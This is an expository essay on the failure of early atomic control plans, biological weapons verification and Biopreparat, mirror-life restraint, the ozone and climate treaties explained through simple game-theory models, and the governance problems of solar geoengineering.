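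The main difficulty with inspection was that making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve much of the same work, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant was for as well as what it did. The consultants cited an estimate that one uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors. These inspectors would have to question people of every rank, keep track of where scientists and probably students worked, and see industrial secrets. The consultants thought Americans would hate this as much as anyone. Talented people would not want such a dreary job. Inspectors also could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. A country that doubted its neighbour's promise would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

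The consultants therefore proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own and mine the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could keep research and power reactors under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to work out anyone's intentions, because any uranium mine or separation plant outside the Authority's control would itself be a violation. The Authority would also do its own research on atomic explosives, so that evaders could not get ahead of it. Its plants would be spread among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and would still have plants on theirs.

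Some of this rested on errors. The consultants thought the Authority could "denature" the fuel it lent out, making it useless for bombs, which is not technically possible. They also thought uranium was scarce enough to control. According to Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, it had proved too abundant for that by the 1950s, so even a successful Authority might have had to change its methods within a decade.

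The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages, starting with raw materials and ending with the bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable rival up to one of the five years it would need to build a bomb. The committee set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. The consultants assured their American readers that if the plan broke down halfway, the United States would still be ahead.

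### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the proposal. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He also added penalties for breaking the agreement, and in his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded that no country be able to veto them. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such penalties. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months.

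Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed to ban the bombs first and discuss controls afterwards.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority | Each country, having promised not to make bombs |
| When the American bombs go | At a late stage, with no date | Once the controls are working | Within three months |
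| What happens to violators | Other countries get early warning and respond | Certain punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes its own citizens; the veto stays |

Much of the debate was about the veto, although it may not have mattered much. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites several critics, including Acheson, who pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise on it.

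The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have learned what the Soviets had and then walked out, having given up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game.

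Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault. The United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months in return for promises that nobody could check. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the plan disingenuous and a way of avoiding the real issue, which was inspection (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). According to a newspaper report, *SOVIET’S PROPOSAL*, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, reminded the commission that thirty countries had signed a ban on the use of gas and bacteria in 1925, but that all the major powers had continued research and built up large stocks.

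Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first, and neither could credibly promise to follow. This commitment problem, which can also lead rational states to war, blocked a treaty.

In the autumn the Soviet position on inspection softened a little, at least on paper. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files in which a Soviet scientific adviser warned in October that his country appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but placed them within the Security Council system. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko still objected to the veto clause and insisted that prohibition come first, according to a cable from the Australian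 Delegation, United Nations (1946). The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

### Could any version have worked?

Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, blames the failure of Acheson's proposal on the growing hostility between the former allies, and suggests that its success might have prevented the Cold War. Zaidi and Dafoe think several obstacles were each enough to cause the failure. Better diplomacy would not have removed these obstacles. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. American commanders, whose army was shrinking fast, needed the bomb to offset Soviet ground forces in Europe. Many officials in Washington expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they did not fear an arms race.

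Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine only remote alternatives, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945, the two powers being equally strong, or an American attack destroying the Soviet programme. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed bombing Soviet atomic plants if Moscow refused to accept the Baruch Plan.

Oppenheimer criticised his own government too. He described the Baruch Plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and thought Washington should have approached Moscow directly at the highest level. But Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones. The pessimists seem to have the better case for 1946. Still, they are arguing from one episode, with much less evidence from the Soviet side than from the American, and the United States never offered Stalin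 a deal in which it gave up something important early.

### What inspection costs the inspected

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection system could have revealed enough to satisfy the Americans without seeming to the Soviets to threaten their survival. Inspectors able to find a secret bomb factory could also gather the information an enemy would need to bomb it. Stalin's government also had reason to fear that foreigners travelling freely would weaken its hold on its own people.

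Extending the prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows how this rules out a treaty that both sides want. In that example, a working treaty is worth 2 to each side, and it holds only if the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty exceeds 1. If the heaviest possible penalty is 1.25, inspectors have to catch more than 80 per cent of violations. If inspection that thorough exposes secrets worth 2.5 to each side, more than the treaty is worth, both will prefer the arms race. If they agree to less thorough inspection, both will cheat.

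Baruch's insistence on punishment made sense because a heavier penalty would allow less intrusive inspection. But in 1946 nobody could have imposed such a penalty on a great power without a war.

Countries can also monitor each other's weapons programs without sending in inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but does not own them, and Stalin's successors kept resisting foreign inspectors for decades. Summerscales credits satellites, earthquake sensors and air sampling with breaking that deadlock by letting countries watch each other's nuclear activities from a distance. A vat of bacteria is easy to hide from these methods, unlike a missile silo or a nuclear test.

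### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of the American stocks. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attack, and disease is slow and unpredictable as a weapon. American officials also saw no advantage in showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, with investigations of suspected use. In 1971 the Soviet Union accepted the idea of a treaty but refused inspections on its territory. The United States did not insist on them, because it had already given up its own biological weapons and doubted that inspectors could verify a ban anyway.

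The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, or equipment for using them as weapons. This went much further than the 1925 agreement, which had only banned use. But whether an agent is legal depends on its purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, but the same culture is illegal if it is meant for a bomb.

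A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Baruch's objection to the Charter therefore applies to this treaty too. In 2022 Russia made the first such complaint, accusing the United States over laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, and the three western permanent members voted against.

### Biopreparat

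The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official texts. In 1973 and 1974, before the treaty was in force, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made some genuine medicines and hid a large part of the weapons programme. Biopreparat had dozens of sites and, by most estimates, 30,000 to 40,000 employees, and the armed forces had their own laboratories. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague, tularaemia, smallpox and the Marburg virus, and tried to breed antibiotic-resistant strains. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could reportedly have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war came.

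Outsiders got one good clue in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western experts found this plausible. The argument lasted until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that almost all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. They estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped.

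Defectors exposed the programme as a whole. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989. His account led to British and American visits to four sites in 1991, but the hosts had cleaned up and used delays to limit what the visitors saw. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. Some of his more alarming claims remain unconfirmed, but he and Pasechnik agreed about what Biopreparat was for. In 1992 Russia promised to end the programme and accept visits. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

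Alibek also wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He stopped believing this only in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found the old weapons plants abandoned. If other Soviet officials sincerely shared that belief, the lack of inspection misled both sides, hiding the Soviet programme from the Americans and the absence of an American one from the Soviets. But governments that want weapons for other reasons find it convenient to believe that their rivals have them. Soviet leaders knew of the American renunciation for two decades and made little effort to check it.

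### Why biology is hard to verify

Almost everything in a biological weapons plant also has a legitimate use. Fermenters make vaccines, antibiotics and beer, and freeze-dryers preserve medicines. Research on how a virus escapes the immune system can help people design a vaccine or a weapon. An army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon to affect a battle, and inspectors can look for stocks that large. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 have confirmed the destruction of all the stocks that its members declared. But bacteria multiply, so a government can destroy its stock before inspectors arrive and regrow it from a small sample after they leave.

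A plant's size doesn't show whether it makes weapons either. In 1999 and 2000 an American defence agency used commercial equipment to build a small plant for growing bacteria in Nevada, to test whether it would be detected. The plant made about a kilogram of a harmless relative of the anthrax bacterium.

Iraq provides the best test of intrusive inspection. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors could go almost anywhere in the country, yet for four years Iraq denied ever having produced biological weapons and said that Al Hakam, its main anthrax factory, made animal feed. The inspectors eventually proved their case, partly by tracing imports. Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, many times what its hospitals could use. Verification in biology can therefore work, but in Iraq it required powers that the UN had only because Iraq had lost a war, and no undefeated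 great power is likely to grant them.

From 1995, members of the convention negotiated a protocol to add some verification. The 2001 draft would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, allowed short visits to a random selection of them, and provided for investigations when one member accused another. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials said the measures would not catch a determined cheat but would endanger secrets in the country's biological defence programme and its drug industry. Supporters answered that the protocol would at least have made it harder to use legitimate factories as cover, as Biopreparat had done. Other governments also had doubts, but the talks could not continue without the United States.

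### Where the talks stand in 2026

*With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that the convention now has 189 members but still no inspection body. Its support office has a few staff, while the chemical weapons treaty's organisation has about 500. Verification is again under discussion, as one of seven subjects before a working group that must report to a review conference in 2027. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the group's August session made progress on a mechanism for following new science, but members still disagreed sharply over how far a country may restrict the transfer of biological materials and technology to others. The group had five negotiating days left when the session ended.

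On 7 December the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the group in Geneva that biological weapons "could unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers" (*UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). He also complained that the convention has no way to verify compliance, and warned that AI and biotechnology are making such weapons easier to develop (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

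The largest biological weapons programme ever built was running for about the first seventeen years of the treaty. Fear of retaliation and the difficulty of using the weapons probably did more than the treaty to prevent a catastrophe in that period, so Guterres's claim that the treaty has helped to prevent one for more than fifty years is hard to accept fully. The treaty has helped to make biological weapons shameful, though, so governments that want them now have to hide them. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 1 in 30 over the next hundred years, far above his figure for nuclear war.

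### Mirror life: restraint before a race

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many biological molecules can come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, and in principle it could live and reproduce like an ordinary one.

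Living things recognise and destroy bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so the immune defences of humans and many animals and plants might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or be unable to break it down. The viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria would mostly be unable to attack it. A mirror bacterium would have trouble digesting much of the food around it, but some nutrients have no handedness, and a mirror version of a bacterium that lives on sunlight would hardly need any others. If it could spread through soil and water and infect many species, there might be no way to remove it. All this is inferred from known biology, since nobody can do the experiment safely.

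The 38 thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody create one or fund work towards one unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe. Several of them had been interested in making such cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one and stopped.

Scientists discussed the warning at a series of meetings in 2025, beginning with one at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for early genetic engineering fifty years before. Many participants there endorsed the call not to create mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee later recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, but neither step binds any government. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover a mirror organism made as a weapon, but it does not forbid making one for research.

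There is less agreement on where the research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and unlike organisms, they cannot reproduce. Ting Zhu, a chemist in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms are still a distant prospect and that fear of them should not halt this work. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, is a harder case because it would make such drugs much easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

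So far, researchers have given up very little by holding back. No army has plans for mirror bacteria, no company depends on them, and most of the useful molecules can be made by ordinary chemistry. The lack of inspectors matters less than it did in 1946, when both powers wanted the bomb for themselves, because hardly anyone would gain from making mirror life while others refrained. The warning might still give ideas to someone who wants to do harm, and a moratorium among scientists would not stop that person. The moratorium would also be harder to maintain if a government decided that mirror organisms had a military use, because its rivals would then have to find out what was growing in its laboratories.

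## The ozone layer and the climate: two shared resources, two outcomes

Unlike mirror bacteria, which hardly anyone would gain from making, cheap energy and refrigeration benefit nearly everyone. The gases they release mix through the whole atmosphere, so each country suffers only a small part of the harm it causes. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from the sun's ultraviolet radiation, and the layer is now recovering. Governments have been negotiating over the climate since the early 1990s, but annual greenhouse gas emissions are now more than 50% higher than in 1990.

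### Why each country leaves the work to others

The best-known account of this problem is *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), which describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the proceeds from it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing. So each keeps adding cows even after the pasture is full, and the grass fails. War, poaching and disease may keep the herds small for centuries, so the problem may appear only once life becomes more stable. Hardin was mainly worried about population growth, and his remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

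A country that cuts its pollution pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country. Suppose each of ten countries can make one unit of effort, which costs that country 1 and gives all ten countries, including itself, 0.3 each. The unit is worth 3 to the world, but the country that makes it gets back only 0.3, so it loses 0.7. It loses the same amount however many others act, because it benefits from their efforts either way. If all ten act, each gains 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2, and if none act, each gets 0, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

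A treaty that countries are free to leave solves only part of the problem. Suppose its members do whatever is best for them as a group. With *k* members, effort is worth 0.3*k* − 1 to each, so they act only if there are at least four of them. In a treaty of four, each gains 0.2, and none has a reason to leave. If one did, the other three would lose 0.1 each by continuing, so they would stop and the country that left would gain nothing. In a treaty of five, each gains 0.5, but a country that leaves gains 1.2 because the other four continue without it. The treaty therefore shrinks to four members, and the world gains 8 instead of 20. The economist Scott Barrett analysed a more general version of this model in 1994 and found that treaties without outside enforcement tend to have few members or to achieve little when they have many.

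### Commons that people run themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people sharing a resource had avoided the ruin Hardin described. Since 1517, the Swiss village of Törbel has barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Near Valencia, farmers have divided scarce irrigation water for centuries through their own court. Hardin later conceded that he should have written about the *unmanaged* commons.

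Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture in economics, *Beyond Markets and States*, also describes laboratory experiments in which anonymous players who could not communicate took too much from a shared resource. When the experimenters let them talk, they took less and earned more, although nothing bound them to keep their promises. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also contradicted the assumption that governments always manage such resources better than users do. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* adds that monitoring works better when insiders do it, and that many people will pay to punish a free rider even when they gain little by it.

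Ostrom derived eight design principles from long-lasting commons. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists clear limits on the resource and on who may use it, rules that suit local conditions and balance what users take with what they contribute, a say for most users in changing the rules, and active monitoring. The other four are penalties that start small, cheap ways to settle disputes, freedom to make rules without interference from higher authorities, and several layers of organisation when the resource is large.

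Most of the methods villages use to manage a shared resource are difficult to apply among states. Nobody can shut a country out of the atmosphere the way a village can cut off a farmer's water. A treaty binds only the governments that accept it, so a majority of countries can't impose a rule on a reluctant minority as a village majority can. Ostrom and four colleagues made the same point in *Science* in 1999, adding that people have only one planet on which to experiment, whereas a village that gets its rules wrong can copy its neighbours. Countries also differ far more than villagers do in what they can afford and what they stand to lose. Monitoring is the easiest method to carry over, because satellites and air samples can reveal what a government would rather hide.

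Ostrom's cases prove that a commons can survive without a central ruler. She also studied failures, but she chose many of her cases because they had lasted, so they don't show how often commons survive this way.

### How the ozone treaty worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap and safe to handle, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the chlorine in them would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* notes that this warning prompted some governments to phase out CFC spray cans by 1980. Scientists did not report the Antarctic ozone hole until 1985.

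The 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required a nearly complete phase-out. Poorer countries got ten more years, and from 1990 a fund paid their extra costs. Every country has since joined. According to MyJoyOnline, a UN-backed panel found that the world has phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances.

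Barrett's explanation starts with what the largest producer could gain by acting alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long run. Americans would gain benefits worth about $1,360 billion even if no other country followed, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, and nearly $3,600 billion if the others did. In the ten-country example, a country gets back 0.3 for each unit of effort, but on these figures the United States would get back about 65 by acting alone. That number depends heavily on the value the agency placed on lives saved far in the future, but even a tenth of it would have made acting alone worthwhile, so the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

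Few companies made CFCs, so governments had to change the plans of a small industry rather than the habits of whole populations. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, had resisted regulation for years, but it could expect to sell the substitutes, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Some countries might still have stayed out, or attracted factories from those that joined. To discourage this, the protocol banned members from trading in CFCs with non-members, and later from importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Suppose that in the ten-country example an outsider loses 0.2 for every member that refuses to trade with it. Once there are four members, it loses 0.8 by staying out, which is more than the 0.7 it would lose by making the effort. A fifth country then joins, which gives the sixth even more reason to join, and so on until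 all ten are members. The threat of trade restrictions turns the prisoner's dilemma into something close to a stag hunt, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. Members rarely had to carry out the threat, which was easy to believe because refusing to trade in one small group of products cost them little.

The protocol has also survived cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production had been close to zero since 2010. Air samples from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China as the main source. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. A secret CFC factory is easier to detect than a secret anthrax plant, because its product escapes into air that anyone can sample.

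If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). These dates come from a 2022 assessment, and the next full one is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the American atmospheric agency NOAA. A single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes the size of the 2026 hole to unusually strong winds around Antarctica. That hole averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, and a NASA scientist estimates that it could have been about 3.5 million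 square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000.

Progress has been slower on the remaining sources. The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because its members assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found much higher emissions, typically 3.6 per cent of production according to Refindustry's *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery*, enough to delay recovery outside the polar regions by seven years. IISD reports that governments postponed a decision on these chemicals in November 2025. The protocol also does not control nitrous oxide, an ozone-destroying gas that comes largely from fertilised soil. In July 2026 Lesotho withdrew a proposal to study it further, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*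 (2026). Millions of farmers use fertiliser and have no easy substitute, so the nitrous oxide problem looks much more like the climate problem.

### Why the climate agreements have achieved less

| | Ozone layer | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of harm | A small group of industrial chemicals | Fuels that supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, plus farming and forest clearance |
| Producers | A few chemical companies | Every country |
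| Substitutes | Available within years for most uses | Now cheap for much electricity, but still expensive for cement, steel and long flights |
| Trade with non-members | Members may not trade in the chemicals | The agreements contain no restrictions |
| Gain from acting alone | Far above the cost for the United States | Usually below the cost for deep cuts |

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets, but only for richer countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Canada, which was going to miss its target by a wide margin, announced in 2011 that it would leave, and faced no penalty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared Kyoto with Montreal using an economic model by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, in which Kyoto would have cost the United States about $325 billion and brought it about $12 billion in benefits. Many economists would now put the damage from warming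 much higher, but even a large error would not close the gap between the two treaties.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined, which fits Barrett's finding that a treaty can attract many members by requiring little of them. Fewer than a third submitted new pledges by the September 2025 deadline, according to Business Today (2025). The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated that the second departure would add about 0.1°C to projected warming.

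The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to a UNEP report summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). To limit peak warming to about 1.7 or 1.8°C above pre-industrial levels and then return to 1.5°C, countries would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent by 2035. Their pledges, if all kept, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent. Long-term warming has reached 1.4°C, according to Carrier Management (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that UNEP projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C with the pledges.

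Emissions are at least growing more slowly, by an average of 0.8 per cent a year since 2016 compared with 1.7 per cent from 1990 to 2015. Much of the slowdown is probably due to technology. Solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). In the ten-country example, if the cost of a unit of effort fell from 1 to 0.25, every country would act without a treaty, because its own share of the benefit would cover the cost. German subsidies and Chinese factories helped lower the price of solar panels, so a few countries acting largely for their own reasons made the problem easier for the others.

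Governments are also starting to try trade measures. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement, fertiliser and a few other goods. Nordhaus argued in 2015 that a "climate club" of countries could attract many members with a modest tariff on all imports from outsiders. But making almost any traded good emits carbon, so a trade penalty is expensive for members too, and outsiders may retaliate. The threat of a penalty is therefore less believable than the threat of a ban on trade in CFCs.

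The ozone treaty has also done a surprising amount for the climate. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs do not harm ozone but trap a lot of heat, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed in the Kigali Amendment to phase them down. The WMO counts 164 parties to the amendment and expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. So governments can cooperate on greenhouse gases when few companies make them and substitutes exist. This is some evidence that the structure of the problem matters more than whether it concerns ozone or the climate.

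### Paying together to avoid a disaster

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues had groups of six students play a game about preventing dangerous climate change. Each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability that they knew in advance. Ten groups played at each level of risk:

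| Risk of losing everything | Groups that reached the target | Average left if each player pays €20 | Average left if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | None | €20 | €36 |

The last two columns follow from the rules and affect how the results should be interpreted. At a 10 per cent risk the groups did better by not paying, so missing the target was not a failure of coordination. At 50 per cent, paying and not paying were worth the same on average. Missing the target left everyone worse off on average only at 90 per cent, and half of the groups still missed it. Yet at that risk, a player who expected the other five to pay €20 each would have gained by paying too, since that left €20 instead of an average of €4. This makes the game a stag hunt, and the groups that failed had a reason to cooperate but lacked trust or were unlucky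 in their timing.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 per cent version and added groups whose members started with different sums. The groups reached the target, but poorer players gave a larger share of their money than richer ones. Results from this game can evidently vary a lot depending on who plays.

In 2012, Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested how well people cooperate to avoid a disaster when they don't know exactly where the danger begins. Each member of a group of ten could buy ten contributions at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every contribution returned €0.05 to each player, but each player lost €15 if the group's total fell short of a threshold. Most groups reached the threshold when they knew it was 150, but when they knew only that it lay somewhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed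 and nearly every group contributed so little that the loss was certain or almost certain.

If everyone knows that the threshold is 150, the game is a stag hunt: once the others have paid their share, a player can spend €5 on the last five contributions and avoid losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. One more contribution costs €1 and lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who makes it. Including the €0.05 return, the contribution is worth €0.20 to that player and €2 to the ten players together.

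With these payoffs, an expensive contribution pays for itself only if the uncertain range is narrower than about 16. Theory therefore predicts a sudden change in behaviour as the range widens, and Barrett and Dannenberg found one in a later experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Climate scientists cannot locate the points of no return for ice sheets or ocean currents nearly that precisely. The 1.5°C limit is a political target, not "some magical climate cliff", as the climate scientist Andrew Weaver told PBS. Uncertain thresholds may still be useful in negotiations. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that players contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none.

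Experiments in which students play for a few euros can show whether people respond to rule changes as theory predicts, because experimenters can change one rule and keep the others fixed, which nobody can do with real treaties. They also show that a group can fail even when its members understand the danger and would all gain from avoiding it. They cannot show how likely states are to fail. Governments bargain for decades, answer to voters and industries at home, can offer each other money or trade, and differ enormously in power. A student who keeps €4 too much may lose the rest minutes later, while the people who would suffer most from warming are often not yet born. Some of these differences make cooperation easier and others harder. Talking helps in the laboratory, even in culturally mixed groups, but in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*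 it did not change the behaviour of committed free riders.

### Could climate change be existential?

Current projections of warming are far below the 15 or 20 degrees in Bostrom's imagined "worse global warming". Warming of 2.8°C could still kill very large numbers of people. UNEP also warns of irreversible changes in ice sheets, frozen soils, ocean currents and coral reefs, though these would not necessarily destroy humanity's potential.

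Some estimates of the direct risk are even lower than Toby Ord's 1 in 1,000. In a 2022 review, John Halstead tried several ways of modelling extinction caused directly by warming and struggled to get above 1 in 100,000. One reason is that the most obvious way heat could make the world uninhabitable requires far more warming than anyone expects this century. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that at around 11 or 12°C of warming, most of the places where people now live would at times be too hot and humid for a person to survive outdoors for long, though cooler regions would remain. Mammals also survived a natural warming of roughly 5°C about 56 million years ago, but they had much longer to adapt and did not depend on harvests.

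Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that such reasoning is too reassuring, because researchers have neglected the worst cases. The climate may respond more strongly to emissions than central estimates suggest, and several disasters could strike at once, so that failed harvests lead to debt crises, migration and war. They argued that extinction had been studied too little to be dismissed, though they did not claim it was likely. Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that exaggerating the danger is also harmful, and that some of the most alarming work relies on emission scenarios that now look implausible.

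A third view is that warming matters mainly as a risk factor, making other catastrophes more likely. Hostile, hungry countries would find it harder to agree about nuclear weapons or dangerous biology. This seems the most convincing way to connect climate change with existential risk, but it makes the size of the risk almost impossible to estimate. If warming raised the chance of an existential catastrophe from all other causes over the next century from 15 per cent to 15.5 per cent (invented figures), its indirect contribution would be five times Ord's estimate for climate change itself. Nobody has the data to tell whether the assumed increase is too large or too small.

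### Solar geoengineering: when one country could do too much

After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, its sulphur formed a haze in the stratosphere that reflected sunlight and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. Aircraft could deliberately create a similar haze. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest programme would cost an average of just over $2 billion a year for its first 15 years. Many countries could afford that, whereas cutting the world's emissions takes trillions of dollars and the cooperation of nearly everyone.

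The country that wants the most cooling can provide it alone, and every other country has to live with the result. Suppose the first of ten countries wants to cool the world by 0.1°C, the second by 0.2°C, and so on up to 1°C, and the cost is too small to matter. Whatever the others do, the tenth country keeps adding sulphur until the cooling reaches 1°C, though the other nine wanted less. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free driver" problem. It is the reverse of the free-rider problem with emissions, where countries do too little because they pay for benefits that go to others.

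Mistakes make the problem worse. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group in which any one member can take a step that affects them all. If cooling the planet is a bad idea, and each of ten countries independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 per cent. Bostrom and his colleagues advise each member to give weight to the others' restraint.

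The political scientist Joshua Horton doubts that one country could act alone. The cooling would last only as long as the flights continued, so a small country would need to keep aircraft and airfields working for decades while stronger powers objected. His argument seems right for small countries, but it is less reassuring about the United States or China, which others could hardly stop. A rival might try to cancel the cooling by releasing gases that warm the planet, which would start a new kind of arms race.

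The effects would also be uneven. Climate models suggest that spraying particles over only the northern hemisphere could bring drought to the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Sulphur particles can also damage the ozone layer, and MyJoyOnline reports that the 2022 ozone assessment warned about unintended consequences of such schemes. A country with a drought would probably blame whoever was spraying, and it could be very hard to prove whether the spraying had caused it.

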